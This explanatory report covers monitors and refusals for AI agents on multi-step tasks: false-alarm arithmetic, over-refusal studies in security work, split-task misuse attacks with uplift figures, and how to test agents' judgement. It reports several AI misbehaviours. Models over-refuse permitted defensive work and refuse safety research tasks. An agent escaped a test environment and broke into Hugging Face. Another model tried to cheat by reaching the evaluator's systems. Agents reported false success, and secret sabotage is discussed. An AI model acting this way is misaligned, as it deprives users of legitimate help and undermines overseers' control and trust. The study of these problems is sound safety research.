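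The damage from sabotage can spread when an agent is doing one part of a larger job. An orchestrator that receives an open refusal can ask why or stop the work. If it receives faulty work that looks finished, it will build on that work, and other agents may too. Sabotage also deprives the provider of evidence, because it looks like ordinary incompetence, while an open refusal can alert somebody to a suspicious request.

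Askell and colleagues want Claude to be open about declining, and they consider it dishonest to deliberately weaken an answer while presenting it as full effort. But Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons, which partly answers the objection that openness helps attackers. A refusal still reveals that the agent is suspicious, and an attacker may rephrase the request or switch to another model, as the one who targeted Telegram applications did. A detailed explanation would help that attacker more.

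Secret sabotage might still slow some attackers down for longer than a refusal would. But the agent would use it at the same level of suspicion as refusal, and so against many of the same people. In the invented example, the agent would give deliberately bad work to about 41 honest users for every stalker, and those users wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

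## What does refusing too much cost?

Refusing too much stops honest people from finishing their work. It can also make everyone less safe if people start ignoring alarms or move to models with fewer safeguards. A monitor that does well in tests can still be wrong nearly every time it flags something in real traffic. For example, if one sequence in 1,000 is harmful, about 99% of the flags from one of the better published monitors would be mistakes. Some harms are bad enough to justify that many false alarms.

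### Why long jobs attract false alarms

People also give agents ordinary work in small steps without stating a purpose. Someone setting up a car-sharing scheme at work might ask an agent which area each colleague lives in, which days they come to the office and when they leave. These requests look much like the stalker's look-ups, and few people would think to explain why they were asking. If the agent wrongly refuses partway through a sequence, the user may lose an hour of work that depended on the missing step, whereas wrongly refusing a single request usually loses them only one message.

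As with the repeated readings described earlier, a longer job gives a monitor more chances to make a mistake. If a monitor checks K harmless steps separately, with an independent chance α of wrongly flagging each, it raises at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. With α at 1%, this is 39% for 50 steps and 63% for 100. To keep it at 1% for 50 steps, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 5,000. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), which gives this formula, points out that checking more steps catches more attacks mainly by raising more alarms of every kind, unless the extra steps contain real evidence. The formula doesn't cover monitors that judge the sequence as a whole.

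Figures from a working product suggest that the effect is real but smaller than the formula implies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees. If the mistakes were independent, about a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked calls would contain at least one wrong block. At Gusto, a company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions contain a block, right or wrong, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many sessions probably have far fewer than 100 checked calls, and the mistakes may cluster in a few sessions.

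Earlier refusals can also make an agent refuse ordinary tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) put refusals into agents' histories and then gave them ordinary tasks. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of these tasks, up from none, and Llama-3.3-70B refused 12.8%, up from 0.6%. Two of the seven models tested barely changed. All seven were open-weight, and nobody has published the same test on the leading commercial models.

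In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) described security researchers whose simple follow-up messages failed because something earlier in the conversation had triggered Claude's safeguards. They had to start a new conversation, which also erases the history that a session monitor depends on.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Pramod and colleagues tested a sequential monitor that caught 95.6% of harmful sequences at a false-positive rate of 10%. If a company ran it on a million sequences, 1,000 of them harmful, the monitor would correctly flag 956 of those. It would also flag 99,900 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

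In general, if π is the share of sequences that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The table shows how this share changes with the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 956 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 956 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
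| 0.1% | 956 | 999 | 49% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, more than nine flags in ten are wrong. The table assumes that recall stays at 95.6% in every row, which is optimistic, because a monitor with fewer false positives normally misses more harmful sequences. Anthropic's check for Claude Code has two stages. The quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If a monitor of whole sequences had the same rates as the two stages together, it would raise 830 correct flags and 3,996 wrong ones, so about 17% of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic was judging single calls and had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on.

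The figure of one in 1,000 is also invented, and misuse may be much rarer. If the rate of misuse were one in 10,000 and the false-positive rate were 10%, only about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag in the first row would need about 8,400 hours for the million sequences. Pramod and colleagues note that earlier research on controlling untrusted AI systems assumed reviewers could look at only 2% of an agent's runs. They also caution against treating their scores as evidence that these monitors are ready to block real traffic.

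Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were on safe runs across four combinations of monitor and test data. These measured shares are lower than the arithmetic suggests, probably because test data contain far more harmful runs than real traffic does. The monitors also gave safe and unsafe runs similar scores, so a higher threshold would not have separated them cleanly. The researchers built a system that moves likely false alarms to the front of the review queue. When reviewers could check only 5% of alarms, it found a third more false alarms than the best existing method. This saves reviewers time but does not help a user whose session the monitor has already stopped.

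### How often security workers meet refusals

Researchers first measured over-refusal with single prompts. OR-Bench, a benchmark released in 2024, tests whether models refuse prompts that sound harmful but aren't. A single-prompt test can't show whether an agent stops at the sixth step because of the first five, or what state it leaves the work in.

Computer security is a good place to look for over-refusal because defenders have to study the techniques attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the students were allowed to do what they were asking about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall refusal rate of 12.2%.

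The researchers compared requests with and without common attack terms, such as "exploit", and requests with and without a statement that the user had authorisation.

| What the request contained | Refused without it | Refused with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack terms | 11.2% | 30.5% |
| A claim of authorisation | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| A claim of authorisation, among requests with attack terms | 28.7% | 50.0% |

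Requests with attack terms were refused 2.72 times as often. Part of that gap may come from the students' tasks rather than the words, since the terms are more common in some tasks than in others. The evidence that claiming authorisation increases refusals is stronger, because the researchers rewrote the same requests without the claim and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. As in the earlier test with claims of authority, honest users would have been refused less often if they had not mentioned permission.

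The 12.2% is probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 responses, this method counted 50% as refusals, while people counted 35%. The models date from 2024, and the conversations had only one turn. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusals with its score in the competition but report no result, so the study doesn't show that refusals made any team lose.

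The best evidence on agents comes from *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always agree to work on obvious practice targets. For everything else, which is most security work, whether to refuse depends on context. To apply these rules, an agent has to find out what the target really is instead of relying on the request.

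The researchers gave eight models 20 tasks, five times each. In one test, the target was a harmless practice server that looked like a real public website from the request alone. In another, it was a real website from one of the four protected sectors, to which the researchers had added flawed pages on their own machines. An ideal agent would accept every task in the first test and refuse every task in the second.

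| Model | Refused, harmless practice server | Refused, real website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | at most 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | at most 5% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | at most 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every harmless target and none of the real ones. Most models here over-refused without gaining the safety that is often said to come with it. An agent looked at the target, recognised what it was and refused in only 18 of 800 runs on real websites.

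The two tests seem to have used different instructions as well as different targets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the target. When the researchers asked models why they had gone ahead, many cited permission that nobody had verified. Campbell and colleagues found the reverse in older chat models, which is another sign that models treat claims of permission inconsistently. The best-known models in the table already have successors, which may behave differently.

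### Costs that refusal rates leave out

Refusal rates count every refusal equally, but an agent that stops halfway can do more damage than one that never starts, as with the flights cancelled too early in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent responding to a break-in might skip a refused step and report that the system is secure, whereas a person could rephrase the refused question or do the work by hand. They did not test this, but it is similar to the false reports of success that Zhou and colleagues saw in SEAM.

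Repeated false alarms also make people trust a monitor less and become less willing to respond to its next warning, according to earlier research cited by Yan and colleagues. Some users remove the checks altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If a company adds more checks, more users may therefore turn them all off.

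Other users switch to a different model when one refuses. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team needed to analyse a large volume of real attack commands. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

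AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* (2026) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who argues that restricting defenders while attackers can use other capable models gives attackers an advantage. Hugging Face's co-founder called for unrestricted models for all defenders, though the company has an interest in open models. An analyst in the same report thought developers should control access better instead of removing safeguards. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, but a company that has to apply during a break-in loses time.

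This is only one case, and nobody has published figures on how many users leave after a refusal. But when honest users move to a private model, the provider can no longer see their work, just as it can't see the work of attackers who move. The provider would also find it harder to notice any later misuse of those users' accounts or systems.

### Who gets refused

Refusals affect some users more than others. In the competition data, the models refused 12.2% of requests on average, but they refused 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none about reading logs. If refusals were independent, someone who made three requests about making systems harder to attack would have an 82% chance of at least one refusal.

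Verification programmes help some of these people, but Anthropic's isn't available on its free plan. Individuals can apply only for its defensive level, so an independent bug bounty hunter can't get the access that a hired tester gets through an employer. These restrictions make sense as a way to limit misuse, since individuals are harder to vet and hold to account, but they also mean that people outside large organisations meet more refusals for the same work.

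Mistaken refusals can also affect people whose work isn't sensitive. In April 2026, Helton asked Claude Code to look for patterns in the configuration options of a common programming tool, and the request was blocked. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes similar reports from other developers. Such complaints show that mistakes happen but not how often, because people rarely write about requests that went through.

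The decision rule from the previous section gives every mistaken refusal the same weight, C. That is too simple if the agent repeatedly refuses the same people. One refusal a year is a minor annoyance, but someone who has a third of their requests refused can't rely on the agent for their job. Even if the overall false-positive rate is low, the agent could be useless to the safety adviser, whose ordinary work resembles a stalker's.

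### When many false alarms are worth it

A monitor can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong. In the million-sequence example, there are about 104 wrong flags for every correct one. If the company refused every flagged sequence, it would do more good than harm as long as each harm it prevented was more than 104 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Helping a stalker find a victim is surely worse than delaying 104 safety advisers, if refusing stops the stalker. At a false-positive rate of 1% and the same recall, the harm would need to be only about 10 times as bad.

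The case for refusing is much stronger when the possible harm is catastrophic, and biology is the usual example. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a legitimate scientist and someone developing a weapon could ask many of the same questions, and that the weapon developer could divide the project into innocent-looking tasks. If an attack would be a million times as bad as a mistaken refusal, refusing every flagged sequence is worthwhile as long as more than about one in a million is harmful.

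If the possible harm is large enough, that argument would justify refusing all work in biology, including research on vaccines and treatments. It also assumes that a mistaken refusal is a small, fixed loss, but a refusal that delays a vaccine or leaves a break-in uncontained can do serious harm. Nobody has good estimates of how often such attacks are attempted or how many a refusal would stop. The argument works best for narrow areas where the danger is extreme and few honest people need help, and worst for broad ones such as computer security.

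A company can also avoid much of the loss by pausing instead of refusing. In the earlier invented figures, a pause causes a twentieth of the loss that a refusal does and stops 30% of harmful users. With those figures, pausing every flagged sequence in the million-sequence example is worthwhile once the harm is about 17 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, compared with 104 times for refusing them all. Anthropic's check for Claude Code applies the same idea to single actions. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. The check mainly catches agents that go beyond what their users asked for, so it would do little to stop a user who wants the harm.

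Asking a person for approval becomes less useful if it happens too often. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But real users also approve 97% of permission prompts, whereas they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for a whole job. Users may therefore think harder about one question on the plan than about 50 on its steps, and aggregate harm is also easier to notice in the plan.

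## How could an agent's judgement be tested?

A test of an agent's judgement has to separate what the agent could have known from what it did with that knowledge. The most direct way is to give one agent the same step several times and change only how much it can read about the rest of the job. The main published tests do only parts of this.

### Changing only the information

A tester can give the agent the stalker's fifth look-up in three separate runs. In the first, the agent receives only that request. In the second, it can also read the first four look-ups and their results. In the third, the tester also tells it truthfully what the timetable is for. The model, tools and request stay the same, so apart from chance, any change in behaviour comes from the added information.

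The tester then repeats all three runs with the adviser's sequence, because an agent might simply become more nervous when it has more to read. A simple measure of judgement is

J = P(agent holds back | harmful sequence) − P(agent holds back | benign twin),

where holding back means refusing, asking or pausing. An agent that always refuses scores zero, as does one that never refuses. Here is an example with invented figures:

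| What the agent can read | Holds back, harmful | Holds back, benign twin | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The step alone | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| The session so far | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| The session and the stated goal | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

Only part of the 50 points the agent loses when it sees the session without the goal is due to bad judgement. Suppose careful people score 60 on the same sessions, also without the goal. Then 20 of the 50 points reflect information missing from the history, and the other 30 reflect evidence that people used and the agent didn't. If the two sequences are identical, as the stalker's and the adviser's can be, people will score zero too, so a zero from the agent isn't evidence of bad judgement. SEAM included a small check of this kind, in which its two annotators judged a sample of the tasks.

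DecompBench tests agents on a step alone and on the whole task, but these conditions differ in the size of the job as well as the information. MT-AgentRisk keeps the session history. Ding and colleagues ran the closest published test of how a stated goal affects an agent. In their experiment, Sonnet did much less harm when given the user's original request than when given the orchestrator's full list of steps.

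For monitors, Pramod and colleagues made a nearly matched comparison by having the same model judge the agent's latest action with and without the earlier messages. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard model that reads the user's request, the session history and the proposed tool call before the call runs. The guard then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an outsider's attack, and whether the call is safe. In *ATBench* (2026), the monitor reads a finished session and gives a single verdict of safe or unsafe. The benchmark has no labels for individual steps, so it can't show whether a monitor would have recognised the harm in time.

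### Measuring how much a split task helps

A test can also ask how much the agent's help was worth to the person misusing it. Brown and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on covert misuse, measure this together with how easily a defender can detect the misuse. They assume an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and can also query a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The "misuse uplift" on a set of harmful tasks T is

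Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

This difference is informative only if the tasks meet three conditions. The weak model must fail at them, the strong model must refuse them when asked directly, and a strong model willing to help must be able to do them. Many older test questions don't qualify. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, which Glukhov and colleagues used in their leakage tests, so WMDP is of little use for measuring how well refusals hold up.

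The main test has 50 multiple-choice biology questions. Each attack can query the strong model at most 12 times per question. The table compares asking directly, the best of four jailbreaks, and the researchers' version of a decomposition attack, with a small Qwen model as the weak model.

| Strong model | Correct, asked directly | Correct, best jailbreak | Correct, split task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
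| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 scores far below chance when asked directly because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Splitting helped most against the models that refused most, and added little against o3-mini, which was already answering most of the questions.

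Two controls suggest that the strong model's answers caused the gain. When the small Qwen model answered its own subquestions, it got only about 28% to 33% of the questions right. On the WMDP questions, which the strong model would answer anyway, splitting them into subquestions made the results worse, so extra queries alone don't explain the gain.

Both models refused more than half of the subquestions (GPT-5 answered 48.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%), so many of the steps must have looked suspicious. The attacker still got about half of the questions right. A test that counted refused steps would have made these models look much safer than they were.

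The uplift also depends heavily on which model the attacker already has. An attacker using Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, got 73% of the questions right both with and without GPT-5's help. Open models have improved since then, so a question that measured uplift in 2025 may no longer do so.

Fifty questions is also a small sample, so for a score near 50%, sampling error alone is about 14 points either way. The paper's margins of error are mostly two or three points, presumably because they reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions. Its 15 questions on computer security showed a smaller uplift, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with.

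### Measuring how detectable it is

Brown and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish pieces of the refused questions from pieces of the WMDP questions that models answer freely. Llama Guard 3 was worse at detecting split questions than jailbreaks, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Split questions remained harder to detect after the researchers trained it on examples of the same attacks, which raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89.

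The researchers then built a stateful monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a model read them together. Llama 3 70B's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained Llama Guard's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The extra evidence helped the more capable model more, which is a reason to test an agent's judgement separately from the information it has.

With one harmful prompt in every 1,000 and the detector set to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 0.3% of its flags were correct when it scored prompts separately, compared with 13.9% when it used the stored prompts. The paper calls the remaining 86.1% a "false-positive rate", but this figure is the share of flags that were wrong. The share of harmless cases wrongly flagged would normally be much lower when harm is this rare.

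The labels are also imperfect, because a question counts as harmful if a safety-trained model refused it, and such models also refuse legitimate questions. The harmless questions come from a collection that other researchers had used to represent dangerous knowledge. A detector's score therefore partly measures how closely it matches the refusals of one developer's model.

### Guard models reading tool use

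Detectors for agents have to read tool calls as well as prompts. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guards on more than 1,000 records of agents using tools over several steps. They took records of successful, harmless work and used software to make a controlled change to each, such as adding an instruction from an outsider or passing a secret key to a tool that didn't need it. Each record stops at the altered step, so the detector has to judge the call before it runs. Because the researchers made the changes themselves, they know where the problem is without asking a model to decide afterwards.

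The guards did poorly at classifying records simply as safe or unsafe. The best balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe records, was about 63%, and flagging everything would score 50%. Qwen3-1.7B flagged almost every record, safe or unsafe, while a Llama guard model flagged under 20% of the unsafe records and under 3% of the safe ones.

Qwen3-14B reached 83.6% when choosing between "benign" and four named kinds of risk. Chen and colleagues conclude that more detailed categories help guards find problems. But the only high scores in this setting came from four Qwen3 models, and no other model reached 60%. When the guards had to choose between "benign" and 12 specific risks, the best score fell back to about 60%.

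Guards' performance on TraceSafe correlated strongly with their ability to read structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with their resistance to jailbreaks (0.05). A guard can't judge a tool call it has misread, so developers should probably check for misreading before blaming its judgement. Guards also did better on records with 15 or more steps than on short ones, which is encouraging for long jobs. This doesn't show that they can tell when harmless steps add up to harm, because TraceSafe mostly contains injections, leaks and faulty tool calls, which a guard can often find in one place.

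### What a fair score needs

To score an agent fairly, a test needs benign twins, which are harmless sequences as similar to the harmful ones as possible. If the twins are about a different subject, an agent can pass by recognising the subject. Some twins should differ from the harmful sequences in a fact the agent can find, as SEAM's do, and others only in a purpose it can't see. For the second kind, the tester should expect the agent to treat both sequences the same way, and can measure how often it refuses when it can't tell which is harmful.

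Tests contain a much higher share of harmful sequences than real traffic, because otherwise they would need to be enormous to include enough of them. Testers can correct for this by using the earlier calculation to estimate how many flags would be right at a realistic rate of misuse. Showing that the false-positive rate is very low is harder. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless sequences with no false alarms. A perfect result on the 583 harmless sequences in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark would show only that the rate was below about 0.5%.

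The score should also record how much the agent had done before it stopped, as the harm-window metric does for monitors. The tester could list what the agent had already handed over or changed.

Giving credit for questions and pauses is harder, because an agent could earn it by asking about everything. AgentAbstain gives the same credit for asking as for refusing. A more demanding test would answer the agent's question and let the run continue. The simulated adviser would tell the truth, the simulated stalker would lie, and a simulated manager would approve only what the rules allow. The agent would then earn credit if its question prevented harm or let legitimate work go ahead, and lose a little credit for each interruption.

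The tester must also confirm that the finished job is harmful. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, a model that read 1,164 supposedly harmful sequences found no concretely harmful action in 105 of them. Some of these attacks may have failed, but others could be cases of aggregate harm in which every action is innocent and only the result is dangerous. Someone has to examine the result to tell which, for example by checking whether the timetable shows where the person will be.

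Finally, the tester should compare that result with what the misuser could have got without the agent. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open models were enough for most existing safety tests. They also count speed as uplift, because a provider's hardware may run the same model far faster than an attacker's own machine. The stalker might be able to compile the timetable by hand in a week, but an agent that does it in a minute still makes stalking easier.

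### Synthetic sessions, model judges and hindsight

Most of these tests use sessions written by models, so detectors can respond to a model's writing habits instead of signs of harm. TraceSafe reduces this risk by editing records of completed tasks, but the edits can be detectable too. Guards did best on edits that left an obvious mismatch in the data, so a high score may partly reflect skill at spotting edits. *ATBench* also pairs safe and unsafe sessions, and people audited all of them. The audit should catch implausible sessions, but it can't make invented ones representative of real users.

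Model judges save a lot of human labour, but their mistakes may not show in the final score. In Brown and colleagues' test, the answer key itself consists of answers that three strong models agreed on, so an error they share would count as correct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was more careful when it used a model to look for cheating in its evaluations. Staff revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found. They reported the results as lower bounds because the judge might still have missed some cases.

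Hindsight is a particular problem for split tasks, because a labeller who knows the ending can see a plan in an ordinary first step. Pramod and colleagues relabelled 548 sequences after removing the stated goal and other details of the outcome. The labelled starting point of the harm stayed the same in 212 sequences and changed in 294, typically to three messages later. The other 42 no longer contained a concretely harmful action. We would expect later starting points if hindsight had affected the earlier labels, although some labels change whenever labelling is repeated.

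The second labeller could still read each session to its end. Under a stricter method, the labeller would see one message at a time and give a judgement before seeing the next. The labeller would then have the same information as an agent at that point, and the labels could also serve as the human comparison described earlier.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that suspects a test may act differently from one that believes the work is real. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how monitors review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. A tester could search that reasoning text for signs of suspicion, but this may become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch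 agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

If an agent writes that it might be in a test, that doesn't show that it believed this or behaved differently as a result. It would help to know how often the agent writes the same thing during ordinary work. If it does so nearly as often as in tests, the remark is weak evidence that it can recognise a test.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could bias a result in either direction. It might refuse more because it thinks someone is checking, or go ahead because it thinks the victim is fictional. Suspicion could also distort a comparison between information conditions, because a single look-up resembles ordinary work, while a full session that ends in a stranger's timetable looks more like something a tester would write. If the agent refuses more often with the full session, it may have recognised the test rather than the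 harm. Benign twins help if they look equally artificial, because suspicion then affects both sides of the comparison. Replaying real work, with the users' consent, would probably help more, but it would supply few harmful examples.

Some agents refuse a test at the outset, so the tester learns almost nothing about what they would have noticed later. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage by four leading models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the safety research they were given.

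### Limiting misuse of the tests

A good test of split tasks contains working examples of harmful tasks, so its creators have to decide who may see them. Brown and colleagues share their biology and security questions only under controlled access, but they published their methods, arguing that secrecy would slow work on defences more than it would hinder attackers.

Kothamasu and colleagues made the DecompBench dataset openly available. Pramod and colleagues plan to release their full benchmark, arguing that its harmful goals were already public, that the new sessions add no more detail than the originals, and that every person, account and tool result is fictional. This argument is reasonable for invented office crimes but much weaker for hard biology questions, where the knowledge would be just as useful outside the test.

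Simulated tools also protect outsiders during a test. In one UK AISI evaluation of cyber skills, a configuration error had made the task impossible to solve, and a model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Controlled access makes results harder to check, and a small developer may not get access at all. But it also helps keep the questions out of training data, from which a model could learn to pass the test without improving its judgement. Outsiders can do part of the checking without the sensitive text. Pramod and colleagues store a monitor's score for every message, so others can recalculate the results or try a different threshold without rerunning any model. The owners of a restricted dataset could likewise publish scores and labels and keep the sessions private.
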